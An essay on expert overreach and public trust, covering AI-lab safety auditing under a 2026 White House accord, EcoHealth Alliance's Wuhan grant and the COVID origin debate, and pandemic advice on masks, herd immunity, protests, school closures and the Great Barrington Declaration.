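Later that month company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that deals with the companies, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January,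 according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### What the auditors could fix

Outside auditors answer part of the objection. An auditor with full access could find that a company skipped a test or interpreted a result too favorably, which the company's own staff may be reluctant to report. But the companies will hire the auditors, and will do so before the standards for internal controls are due. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but outsiders set the accounting standards and a regulator inspects the audit firms.

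Although its wording is vague, the 2026 pathogen policy is more demanding about review. The board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly every year. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year the board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work was not dangerous. These audits are the part most worth copying, because they address the weakness in the 2017 framework. An AI auditor who examines only the models that a company has already called dangerous would miss the most important mistakes.

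An auditor can check that a company kept to its risk threshold, but even a very good audit would not settle who should set that threshold. Setting it means judging how much risk to other people's safety is acceptable. Elected officials have a better claim to make that judgement, and the task force gives them a way to take part. Their claim would be stronger if they published the framework and put it to a vote in Congress.

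The government also has less power over AI companies than it had over virologists. NIH could halt 40 projects because it was paying for them. The big AI companies don't depend on federal research grants, so halting their work would probably require a new law. This protects the companies from sudden policy changes, but a frustrated public may turn to easier targets, such as AI risk groups, which are much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

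Some of those groups may be asked to do the audits. METR and Redwood Research have already investigated one serious incident on OpenAI's premises. A group that does such work would be in much the same position as the 2017 review committee, sharing the blame for projects it never got to examine. Before agreeing, it should ask for the right to examine models that the company considers safe and to publish its findings.

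## EcoHealth Alliance and the early statements on COVID's origin

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, spent years looking for animal viruses that might infect people. It also passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where doctors first saw COVID. People who suspected EcoHealth could point to contracts, whereas those who suspected Event 201 had only a coincidence. Republican and Democratic investigators later confirmed much of what EcoHealth's critics had complained about.

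Investigators have not shown that EcoHealth caused the pandemic, and the origin of the virus is still unsettled. Scientists sounded sure about the origin in early 2020, and even those who turn out to be right could still have overstated the evidence or failed to tell readers about their own interests.

### How much money went to Wuhan

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that Anthony Fauci ran, gave EcoHealth a grant to study the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, led the project. Field teams sampled bats in Chinese caves, and researchers at the Wuhan institute combined parts of different bat viruses into hybrids, called chimeras, to learn which kinds might infect people.

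EcoHealth had spent $3,376,503 of the $3,748,715 award by July 2021, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Wuhan institute received $600,000, according to *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*, or about 16% of the award. The Intercept (2023) and others have correctly reported a figure of nearly $8 million, but it covers three NIH grants, two of which did not involve the Wuhan institute.

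In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, led by Tulsi Gabbard, published *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. It accuses Fauci of providing "millions in US taxpayer dollars" for research at the institute. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, since the whole bat coronavirus grant came to less than $4 million and most of it went elsewhere.

### The rule about tenfold growth

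NIH decided that the project did not need the special review for enhanced pathogens, so the main safeguard was a condition in the grant. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) traces that condition to May 2016, when NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its plans fell under the funding pause on gain-of-function research. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop work and call NIAID if any of them grew much better than expected.

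NIAID accepted the offer and made it binding. If a hybrid grew by more than "1 log" over the virus it came from, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and report the result. One log is a factor of ten, so a hybrid that reached 10 million copies where its parent reached 900,000 would just break the limit. In 2018 NIAID reworded the condition to require immediate notice and warned that further work might need review. (It had left the condition out of the 2017 award notice by mistake.)

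EcoHealth filed its fifth annual report on 3 August 2021, almost two years after the due date of 30 September 2019. In it, NIH staff found an experiment in which some hybrid viruses had caused substantially higher death rates and seemed to have grown more than tenfold. They found no sign that EcoHealth had told NIH about these results at the time.

Daszak answered that EcoHealth had already described the same experiment in its April 2018 report. NIH's experts compared the two accounts and thought they more likely than not described different experiments. The original laboratory notebooks could have settled the question, but EcoHealth did not have them. It forwarded NIH's requests to the Wuhan institute and got no reply. Federal rules required EcoHealth's agreement with the institute to guarantee access to such records, but it didn't.

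EcoHealth blamed its late report on a lockout from NIH's online system, but NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, Daszak had given a different reason, saying that after NIH renewed the grant "we assumed we didn't need to" file. Many grantees file late, but giving an excuse that the logs contradicted gave investigators a reason to doubt everything else Daszak told them.

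It is less clear whether the virus's growth broke the limit. EcoHealth denied that the experiment showed enhanced growth. The auditors did not judge the science, and Democrats on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic concluded only that the results "arguably" broke the limit. The hybrids could not have turned into the COVID virus because, as NIH said in 2021, the viruses in these experiments were genetically far too distant from it.

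The auditors also criticized NIH, whose staff had not followed up on the missing report for almost two years. The auditors found that EcoHealth had charged $89,171 in costs that it should not have, on items such as bonuses, tuition and travel. EcoHealth repaid the money.

### A wrongful termination, then a justified one

NIH had treated EcoHealth badly before any of this came out. On 19 April 2020, soon after Donald Trump took up the idea that the virus had come from the Wuhan institute, NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute while it reviewed the allegation. Five days later it cancelled the whole grant "for convenience". The auditors later found that NIH had given no valid reason and had not provided the information EcoHealth needed to appeal. That July NIH reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter. Its demands included an outside inspection of the Wuhan laboratory,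 which a small American nonprofit had little hope of arranging.

So EcoHealth had a legitimate grievance, and its supporters had some reason to see later inquiries as further unfair treatment. But those inquiries produced dated letters and computer logs. HHS's *Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) cut the organisation off from federal funding in May 2024. On 17 January 2025, HHS barred both EcoHealth and Daszak from federal grants and contracts for five years.

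In the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025), Republicans credited evidence from their own subcommittee, but the Biden administration made both decisions, the second three days before it left office. Democrats on the subcommittee had already published what still seems the fairest short verdict, in a report whose title stated that EcoHealth "Did Not Cause the COVID-19 Pandemic" but had engaged in "Questionable Professional Conduct".

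EcoHealth dismissed Daszak on 6 January 2025. It also offered to accept an independent monitor and to give up work on recombinant viruses, such as its hybrids. The HHS official in charge wrote that the changes "came too late, so I do not believe in their authenticity". NIH had been writing to EcoHealth about its concerns for years, and an offer to accept a monitor would have looked far more sincere in 2021.

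### The letter in *The Lancet*

In February 2020, before most people had heard of EcoHealth, *The Lancet* published online a letter from 27 scientists supporting their colleagues in China. The signatories said that scientists from several countries "overwhelmingly" concluded that the virus came from wildlife, and they condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". That wording covers the theory that a technician caught a bat virus at work and took it home, as well as the theory that the virus came from a secret weapons programme. The signatories declared no competing interests.

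Daszak had drafted the letter and recruited people to sign it. The campaign group US Right to Know later obtained emails in which he said the statement should not be identifiable as coming from any one organisation. He also discussed with his collaborator Ralph Baric whether the two of them should keep their names off it. Baric agreed that signing would look "self-serving" and did not sign, but Daszak did.

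A laboratory accident in Wuhan would have implicated an institute that Daszak's organisation funded, and threatened research that his organisation depended on. He therefore had a competing interest, even if every word of the letter was true. In his defence, the connection was no secret among virologists, because he had published papers with Wuhan researchers for years. But a journalist or minister reading the letter would not have known about it, and the letter declared no competing interests.

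*The Lancet* published an addendum in June 2021, sixteen months later. The editors acknowledged that readers had questioned the declaration, said they had asked the 27 authors to reconsider their competing interests, and printed a longer statement from Daszak about EcoHealth's work in China. By then WHO had put him on the international team that went to Wuhan to study the virus's origin, and he was leading a task force on the same question for a *Lancet* commission.

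The missing disclosure did more damage than the interest would have done by itself. If Daszak had written one sentence about the Wuhan grant, readers could have allowed for it and still weighed his argument, and he knew the animal side of the subject as well as almost anyone. Because other people found the connection, and found emails about hiding the letter's source, many readers concluded that he had something worse to hide. (A later section describes trials of what disclosure does to trust.)

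### "Proximal Origin" and the private messages

The most influential scientific paper of those months was "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research and four colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. They argued from the virus's genome that nobody had deliberately engineered it, and added that they did "not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible."

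They had been much less certain in private. On 31 January Andersen had emailed Fauci that some features of the virus potentially looked engineered, and the next day the two joined a call with other scientists to discuss it. In early February Andersen told his co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely", because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. Another author, Andrew Rambaut, worried about the political uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that since they could not tell an escape from natural evolution, they should be content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. In April, a month after the paper came out, Andersen wrote that he was still not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in laboratory culture.

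These messages became public in 2023, and Andersen explained them to Congress that July. He said he had started with a suspicion, tested it and changed his mind, as scientists are supposed to. The part of the virus that binds to human cells had looked suspiciously well adapted to them, until researchers reported a very similar one in coronaviruses from pangolins. This meant the feature could be explained without a laboratory.

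That explains well why the authors dropped the engineering theory between January and March, but it doesn't justify ruling out "any type" of laboratory origin. A pangolin virus shows that a feature can evolve naturally, but natural viruses can also escape from a laboratory that collects them. The pangolin virus also doesn't explain Andersen's April message, which he wrote after the paper was out. Oddly, the authors had conceded just before their strongest sentence that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other theories. If they had ended there, their published view would have matched their private doubts.

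### What the scientists were facing

The rumours of early 2020, about Event 201 and other subjects, were often absurd and sometimes vicious. At the end of January a team posted a draft paper claiming an "uncanny" likeness between the new virus and HIV, then withdrew it within days after other scientists pointed out its errors. The signatories of the *Lancet* letter said they feared such rumours would endanger data sharing with Chinese scientists, on whom everyone else then depended for information.

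Many scientists who spoke publicly also received threats. *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had talked to the media about COVID, and 15% reported death threats. The respondents chose to take part, so the share among all such scientists may be lower. Researchers studying COVID's origin were among those threatened. Critics accused Andersen of changing his conclusion in return for an NIH grant, although reviewers had scored his application in November 2019, before anyone had reported the virus.

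Under that kind of pressure, scientists understandably defended one another and stopped distinguishing hostile questions from reasonable ones. The pressure explains the *Lancet* letter's tone better than it explains why Daszak left out the disclosure in February 2020, before he had become a well-known target himself.

### Where the virus came from

According to The New Atlantis, the mainstream scientific view is still that the virus probably spread naturally from animals to people. The 2003 SARS virus spread that way, and investigators found close relatives of it in animals sold at Chinese markets. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped 155 of Wuhan's earliest known COVID cases and found that they clustered around the Huanan seafood market, including cases with no known link to it. Swabs later showed genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it, at the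 same market stalls.

Nobody has found an infected animal, though. The authorities cleared the market before anyone tested the live mammals sold there. A swab can show that a raccoon dog and the virus were in the same place, but not that the animal was infected. Critics also argue that the map is skewed because doctors were looking for patients with links to the market.

The case for a laboratory accident is circumstantial but worth taking seriously. The Wuhan institute had a large collection of SARS-like bat viruses, and DiEuliis and Giordano (2022) point out in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* that laboratory workers in Asia had caught infections at work several times before. In 2018 EcoHealth, the institute and Baric asked a Pentagon research agency to fund a project that included adding cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. These short stretches of protein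 can help a virus enter cells, and the COVID virus has one while its closest known relatives do not. The agency turned the project down, and no one has shown that any laboratory did the cleavage-site work. China has not released the records that might rule it out.

In July 2026 the White House called a laboratory incident the most likely origin. Khollam (2026), in *White House reignites COVID-19 lab leak debate with explosive claims against Fauci*, lists its main arguments:

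- **A feature "not observed in nature".** If this means the cleavage site, it is too strong. Other coronaviruses, including MERS, have such sites naturally.
- **A single introduction into humans.** Scientists dispute this. One group inferred from early genomes that the virus had jumped at least twice, which would favour the market, but a later correction to their calculations weakened the result.
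- **Sick researchers at the institute before the market cases.** American intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that some staff had been ill in autumn 2019, with symptoms that could have been COVID or several other illnesses.

US intelligence agencies have never agreed on the virus's origin. In 2023 four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure, all with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence. The CIA had been undecided, but in January 2025 it also came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. "Low confidence" means that an agency has thin or fragmentary information and could easily change its mind. All the agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisers judged that the available evidence pointed towards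 an animal source, but said they could not exclude a laboratory accident without more information from China.

On this evidence a natural origin seems somewhat more likely, though a fair-minded person could still lean the other way. In February 2020 scientists did not yet have the map of early cases or the swab results. They had good grounds to reject the idea of a bioweapon and to consider a natural origin more likely, but nothing that justified calling the idea of an accident a conspiracy theory.

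### Corrections that looked like confessions

After scientists called the laboratory theory a conspiracy theory, fact-checkers and social media companies treated it as one. For a time, Facebook removed posts claiming the virus was man-made. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate both the laboratory theory and a natural origin, and Facebook dropped its rule the same day. *The Lancet* published its addendum the following month.

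Updating a journal disclosure is normally routine, but people who have called a question illegitimate can't later treat it as open without seeming to admit fault. If the signatories had written in 2020 that an accident was possible but unlikely, the later news would only have changed the odds. Because they had condemned the idea, each new document seemed to show that they had known better all along, and in the case of Andersen's messages that was partly true.

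The same label, "conspiracy theory", had also covered claims that deserved it, such as the story that Event 201's organisers had planned the pandemic. When respectable newspapers began to discuss a laboratory leak, believers in a planned outbreak could say that experts had called that idea a conspiracy theory too. An accidental leak would contradict their claim, because it would mean that nobody had planned the outbreak. But someone who has just learned that experts were wrong to dismiss one theory may not notice that the two conflict.

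DiEuliis and Giordano separate the claims in a single paragraph of their 2022 article, writing that ample evidence rules out bioweapons work and that there are indications of both a natural origin and a laboratory leak. The 27 signatories could have made the same distinction two years earlier and still defended their Chinese colleagues. No one has measured how much the letter damaged trust. Few members of the public can have read it, but its main phrase reached millions through news reports and fact-checks.

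David Morens, a senior adviser to Fauci, made matters worse by using a private email account to keep his correspondence out of reach of public records requests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* lists destruction of records among the charges. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the government, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). The hidden discussions included an effort to revive a coronavirus grant. Morens admitted hiding records, which is not the same as hiding where the virus came from, but people who already suspected a cover-up could now cite his guilty plea. Prosecutors did not charge Fauci in the case.

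Officials who blame a laboratory leak are now taking the same risk. Gabbard's office called the Wuhan research "widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak that started the pandemic, although most of the agencies that favour a laboratory origin had reported only low confidence in it. If someone finds evidence of an animal origin, such as an old frozen sample from an infected raccoon dog, her successors will have to explain what officials knew and when.

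## Public health advice that went beyond the evidence

Advice about masks, schools and gatherings reached far more people than the early statements about COVID's origin. In giving it, officials and health professionals sometimes sounded more certain than they were, or presented a moral choice as a scientific finding. This is expert overreach, which means claiming expert authority for statements that go beyond the evidence or rest on value judgements. Preparedness organisations issued little of the advice, but they belong to the same profession as the people who gave it.

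In late 2021, Peter Sandman, a retired consultant who advised companies and health agencies on how to talk about risk, listed the profession's mistakes in *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, published the commentary on its website. Sandman wanted officials to stop complaining that people didn't trust them and ask what they had done to earn trust.

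Four of the errors he describes matter most here. Over-reassurance means leaving the public less alarmed than the experts are. False certainty means stating a guess as a fact. An expert presents a value judgement as science by passing off a choice between things people care about, such as health and education, as a finding. Shaping a message to steer behaviour means choosing what to say for its effect on listeners, usually by selecting convenient facts and only occasionally by lying.

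### Masks in early 2020

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. According to 10News, he wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. He didn't explain why masks would protect health workers but not the public. On 8 March Anthony Fauci told the television programme *60 Minutes* that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask."

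*Marco Rubio says Anthony Fauci lied about masks. Fauci didn't* (Greenberg, 2020) quotes more of that interview. Fauci also said that a mask "might even block a droplet", that he was not against people wearing one, and that health workers and the sick needed them most. Masks were in short supply, and officials had no good trials of their use in everyday life. Most officials also thought that people without symptoms did little to spread the virus, although doctors had been reporting possible cases of such spread since January. This evidence supported saying that masks might help a little and that hospitals needed them more. Fauci came close to saying so on 27 March. A week later the CDC advised everyone to wear cloth face coverings, citing new studies of spread by people without symptoms.

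The best-known trial, *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022), came later. It randomly assigned 600 villages in Bangladesh to receive free masks and encouragement to wear them, or to carry on as before. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. In the comparison villages, 76 people per 10,000 had both COVID-like symptoms and antibodies in their blood, compared with 68 per 10,000 in the mask villages, a reduction of about 9% after statistical adjustment. The reduction was 11% in villages that received surgical masks, while the result for cloth masks was compatible with a similar benefit or none. People in the mask villages also kept slightly further apart, contrary to WHO's worry that masks would make people careless.

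The evidence is still disputed. *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* points out that the two groups of villages differed in size by about as much as they differed in infections. Staff knew which villages were getting masks, so the way they recruited people could explain the result. Only about 40% of the people with symptoms agreed to a blood test, which adds to the doubt. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, had reviewed such trials, and in 2023 many commentators cited its review as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) called that reading inaccurate and described the results as inconclusive. Adams was wrong to sound certain in February, and so were the people who later spoke of cloth masks as if they were proven to work.

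Fauci has defended the mask advice in several ways. In the summer of 2020 he said that officials had been worried about a shortage, according to PolitiFact. He later told an interviewer that he had changed his mind when the facts changed, according to the Cato Institute. Both explanations can be partly true, but they are in tension, because new facts about the virus don't explain advice that officials gave to save masks for hospitals. He was more direct by 2022, when he was asked whether he would take back what he had said and answered that he "would have analyzed it a little bit better", as PolitiFact reported.

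Greenberg rated the accusation that Fauci lied as false, which seems right because Fauci mentioned the shortage in the same interview. Adams's tweet is the clearest case of false certainty. Federal health agencies were also too reassuring. On 2 March the CDC and the FDA advised the public against respirators and said that the immediate risk from COVID was "considered low", although a week earlier Nancy Messonnier of the CDC had warned reporters that disruption to everyday life might be severe. By the end of March, more than 4,300 Americans had died of the disease.

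### The herd immunity figure

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other person, and the outbreak shrinks. If each case would infect R0 people in a population with no immunity, the share who must be immune is

1 − 1/R0.

With an R0 of 3, the early estimate for COVID, the herd immunity threshold is 67%, which is why experts spoke of 60–70%. With an R0 of 5, the threshold is 80%.

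During 2020, Fauci raised his public estimate of how many people would need to be immune to reach herd immunity from the usual 60–70% to "70, 75 per cent" around November, and to as high as 85% by mid-December. He told *The New York Times* (reprinted in Deccan Herald as *How much herd immunity is enough*) that he had done this deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because the country seemed ready to hear what he really thought. He had said 70–75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He privately believed the answer might be close to 90%, but feared that saying so would discourage people.

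At the time, nobody knew the herd immunity threshold. Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist who had warned about gain-of-function research, told the same reporter that he could solve the equation if someone gave him the inputs, but that "nobody knows them" yet. The CDC declined to give an estimate. A threshold of 85% implies an R0 of nearly 7, above the 4 to 6 that experts thought large superspreading events might produce. However, a faster-spreading variant had just appeared in Britain.

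Later variants made the argument largely irrelevant. Immunity against infection faded within months, and people who had already been ill or vaccinated caught the virus. In 2022 Fauci, David Morens and a third colleague argued in an article that the classical idea of herd immunity may not apply to COVID.

After critics attacked the interview, Fauci told CNN that his figures were "pure estimates" and that the true range was 70–85%, according to the Washington Examiner. He also said he had based them on measles, not polls, as KTVU reported in *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told the *Times* a few days before. In his favour, his figures stayed within the range that other scientists considered plausible, and the public learned about the polls only because he volunteered the information.

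Fauci's lower figure for the herd immunity threshold is the clearest example of a message shaped to steer behaviour. It was also over-reassuring, because it made normal life seem closer than he thought it was. No one has shown that it persuaded anybody to get vaccinated. But after that interview, anyone who heard a number from Fauci could reasonably wonder whether it was his actual estimate or a lower one he thought people would accept. He gave a better answer in the same interview when he said, "We really don’t know what the real number is."

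### The open letter of June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in late May 2020, people across the United States protested while many states still restricted gatherings. Infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington wrote an open letter about the protests, and more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed it. They wrote that, as public health advocates, "we do not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission". They supported the protests as vital to public health because racism shortens Black Americans' lives. They added that their support did not extend to all gatherings, and singled out protests against stay-at-home orders, which they described as rooted in white nationalism.

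That week, Jennifer Nuzzo, then an epidemiologist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote on Twitter that the public health risks of not protesting against systemic racism "greatly exceed the harms of the virus".

Scientists already had some evidence that the virus spread much less outdoors. The signatories could have told everyone that a masked outdoor crowd was safer than an indoor one, and that advice would have applied equally to marches against racism and against lockdowns. They also had good evidence that Black Americans were dying of COVID at higher rates. But nobody had estimated how many lives the protests would save, so nobody could say the benefit exceeded the risk of infection. As citizens, the signatories had every right to weigh a cause they believed in against a danger they couldn't measure, but epidemiologists have no special authority on which causes justify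 a risk to other people.

The protests don't seem to have caused a surge in cases. The economist Dhaval Dave and his colleagues compared American cities with and without protests and found no sign that cases grew faster in the following weeks. They also found that other residents stayed at home more during the protests, which may have offset infections among the marchers. The result can't vindicate the letter, because the signatories did not have it when they signed, and it would support other outdoor gatherings just as much.

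The best defence of the letter is that the protests were going to happen anyway. The signatories asked protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, and asked the police not to use tear gas or hold people in crowded jails. This was ordinary harm reduction, and few people would remember the letter if it had stopped there. The signatories also spoke for themselves, not for any health agency.

Sandman suggests in a commentary for CIDRAP that the letter was the "politicization watershed moment", when many conservatives decided that public health was a left-leaning enterprise. That is plausible but unproven. Republicans' trust in scientists fell over the following eighteen months, but no poll can isolate the letter's effect. Even so, the letter clearly presented a value judgement as science, because its rule depended on what a crowd was for, as people who had missed a parent's funeral could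 see.

### Long school closures

Almost every American school closed in March 2020. Children spread flu easily, so officials had reason to expect them to spread the coronavirus too, and closing for a few weeks was a sensible precaution. It is harder to explain why many pupils in large cities were still learning from home a year later.

By the summer of 2020, doctors knew that COVID seldom made children seriously ill. Denmark had reopened classrooms for its youngest pupils in April without an obvious surge in cases, and in June the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to aim to have students physically present. The risk to teachers and pupils' families was less clear. In January 2021, three CDC scientists wrote in *JAMA* that they saw little evidence that schools had contributed meaningfully to the spread of the virus. The following month, the CDC issued guidance that still tied full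 reopening to local infection levels, which were high in most of the country.

Between 2019 and 2022, the average score of 13- and 14-year-olds on the national mathematics test fell by eight points, the largest drop on record. Dan Goldhaber and his colleagues found that pupils who learned remotely for most of the 2020–21 school year lost about half a year's normal progress in mathematics, while those who were mostly in classrooms lost about a fifth of a year's. The gap between rich and poor schools also widened most where teaching stayed remote. School closures can't explain the whole decline, since scores also fell in places that reopened early.

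Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, defended the officials after a Senate hearing this July. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, he complains of "revisionist history" from critics who forget that officials were reacting to the deaths of more than 1,500 children. But he also says most of those children died in 2021 and 2022. Officials who closed schools in March 2020, or kept them closed that autumn, could not have been reacting to those later deaths. The deaths do show that the virus was more dangerous to children than some critics admit.

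A better defence is that health officials didn't make most of these decisions alone. Governors, school boards and teachers' unions all had a say, and many parents were frightened. Experts still influenced the decisions, and the phrase "follow the science" implied that science had settled the matter. Researchers could at best estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent and how much learning students would lose, and someone still had to judge whether preventing those infections justified the lost learning.

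Sandman thinks health officials can choose between two honest roles. They can speak only for health and leave the decision to politicians who also weigh other things, or they can make the decision and weigh those things themselves. In his view, they insisted on deciding but considered only health. Francis Collins, who ran NIH during the pandemic, later conceded much of this, saying that public health people "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and none to whether their advice ruins the economy or keeps children out of school.

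### The Great Barrington Declaration

The most prominent dissent came from three professors, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. On 4 October 2020 they published the Great Barrington Declaration, named after the Massachusetts town where a free-market think tank had hosted them. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, especially to the young and the poor, and proposed "focused protection". People at low risk would return to normal life, including school, and build immunity by catching the virus. Society would shield the old and the sick, for example by testing nursing home staff often and delivering groceries to retired people.

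Four days later Collins emailed Fauci and others. He called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and wrote that the proposal needed "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". When the email became public in December 2021, Collins stood by it and said the proposal would have caused a great many deaths.

Many other scientists published substantial objections that October in *The Lancet*, in the John Snow Memorandum. They argued that it was impossible to isolate vulnerable people, who made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions and often lived with younger people or depended on them for care. They also pointed out that nobody knew how long immunity lasted, and that infection could leave younger people ill for months.

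A rough calculation, using round numbers for illustration, shows how much the plan depended on shielding older people. If 180 million Americans under 65 caught the virus and 1 in 1,000 of them died, there would be 180,000 deaths, even with perfect protection for everyone older. If one in ten of the 54 million Americans aged 65 and over also caught it, and 5% of those died, there would be another 270,000 deaths. The Declaration gave little detail on how to limit deaths among older people, although nursing homes had been trying to do so since March and often failing.

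The Declaration was also badly timed. Five weeks later, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, so anyone who could avoid infection for a few more months stood to gain a great deal. The policies governments followed were hardly a success either, and about 300,000 Americans died of COVID in the five months after the Declaration. Much of the later evidence supports the Declaration's position on schools. But it also overreached, by presenting an untested plan and a judgement about acceptable deaths as what public health required.

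Collins's request for a published rebuttal was troubling because he ran the largest public funder of medical research in the world. He also repeated the word "fringe" to a newspaper within days. A young researcher with doubts about lockdowns would have understood the risk of sharing them. Still, asking for a rebuttal is not censorship, and scientists are supposed to attack one another's premises. The three also had some influence, since they had met the US health secretary that same week. Lipsitch, who thought the plan was dangerous, responded better by debating Bhattacharya that November in an online event held by *JAMA*, where viewers could judge both sides' arguments.

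Sandman calls the wider problem "fake consensus", a form of false certainty that a whole profession produces together. If 20% of experts hold a minority view and most of them keep quiet, the 2% who speak up look like cranks, and reporters conclude that everyone else agrees. He takes no position on whether the Declaration was right, but thinks the mainstream was badly wrong to try to silence the people who wrote it. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff later joined a lawsuit accusing the government of pressing social media companies to suppress such views. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the government had broken the law. The following year Bhattacharya became director of NIH, the job Collins had held.

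### What officials can say for themselves

Health officials had to act before the evidence was available. Waiting for a trial like the one in Bangladesh would have meant giving no advice on masks for more than a year. In early 2020, the warnings that proved right were mixed with many that proved wrong, which made them harder to pick out than they are now.

Much of what officials urged also saved lives. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. A later, more sceptical analysis, led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, put the figure at about 2.5 million through 2024. Both estimates come from models and they differ enormously, but even the lower one would be a great success. The benefit of lockdowns is harder to establish, because people also stayed at home voluntarily. New Zealand offers some of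 the best evidence for acting early. It kept the virus almost entirely out until most adults had been vaccinated, and had far fewer deaths per person than the United States, though it had the advantage of being a remote island.

Officials also faced deliberate lies. Russian outlets spread the Event 201 story, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to disparage a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines. Honest advice would not have stopped any of this. But officials made their work harder by using the word "misinformation" too broadly. Sandman would keep it for demonstrable falsehoods. He thinks officials should argue against opinions they disagree with and explain the context of true but misleading facts, without calling either misinformation. People who believe an agency has misled them are unlikely to accept its corrections of others.

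### The preparedness paradox

Another defence is harder to test. When people prevent a disaster, everyone else sees only the burden of the precautions and may conclude that there was never any danger. This is often called the preparedness paradox.

The usual example is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would treat 2000 as 1900. The fault was real, and an unrepaired hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax. Countries such as Italy spent much less and also had few failures. They may have relied less on old software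 or benefited from other people's fixes, or some of the spending elsewhere may have been unnecessary.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 looks superficially similar. That winter a new flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme that month because there was about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. No pandemic came, but this wasn't because of the vaccine, since the virus had disappeared months before the first injections in October.

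The 1976 precautions looked like an overreaction because, with hindsight, they were one. Officials were right to worry and to have vaccine made, but the government combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it. It could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, blamed "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meager evidence" and faulted officials for not planning when to reconsider.

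With both Y2K and the swine flu programme, the public saw experts give a warning, the government spend a lot of money and no disaster arrive. An official who credits prevention every time holds a belief that no outcome could disprove. The planned-outbreak theory is so hard to shake for the same reason. Sandman noticed that during COVID, officials thanked the public for following advice when cases fell and blamed people for not following it when cases rose. They also credited COVID precautions for the disappearance of flu in 2020–21, although flu had vanished in China too, where normal life had mostly resumed.

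The remedy is to compare places that took a precaution with similar places that didn't, and to say in advance what result would make officials change course. Sandman suggests that when officials end a mask rule, they tell people what level of infection would probably bring it back. People can then see whether officials follow the standard they set.

### Admitting mistakes under threat of prosecution

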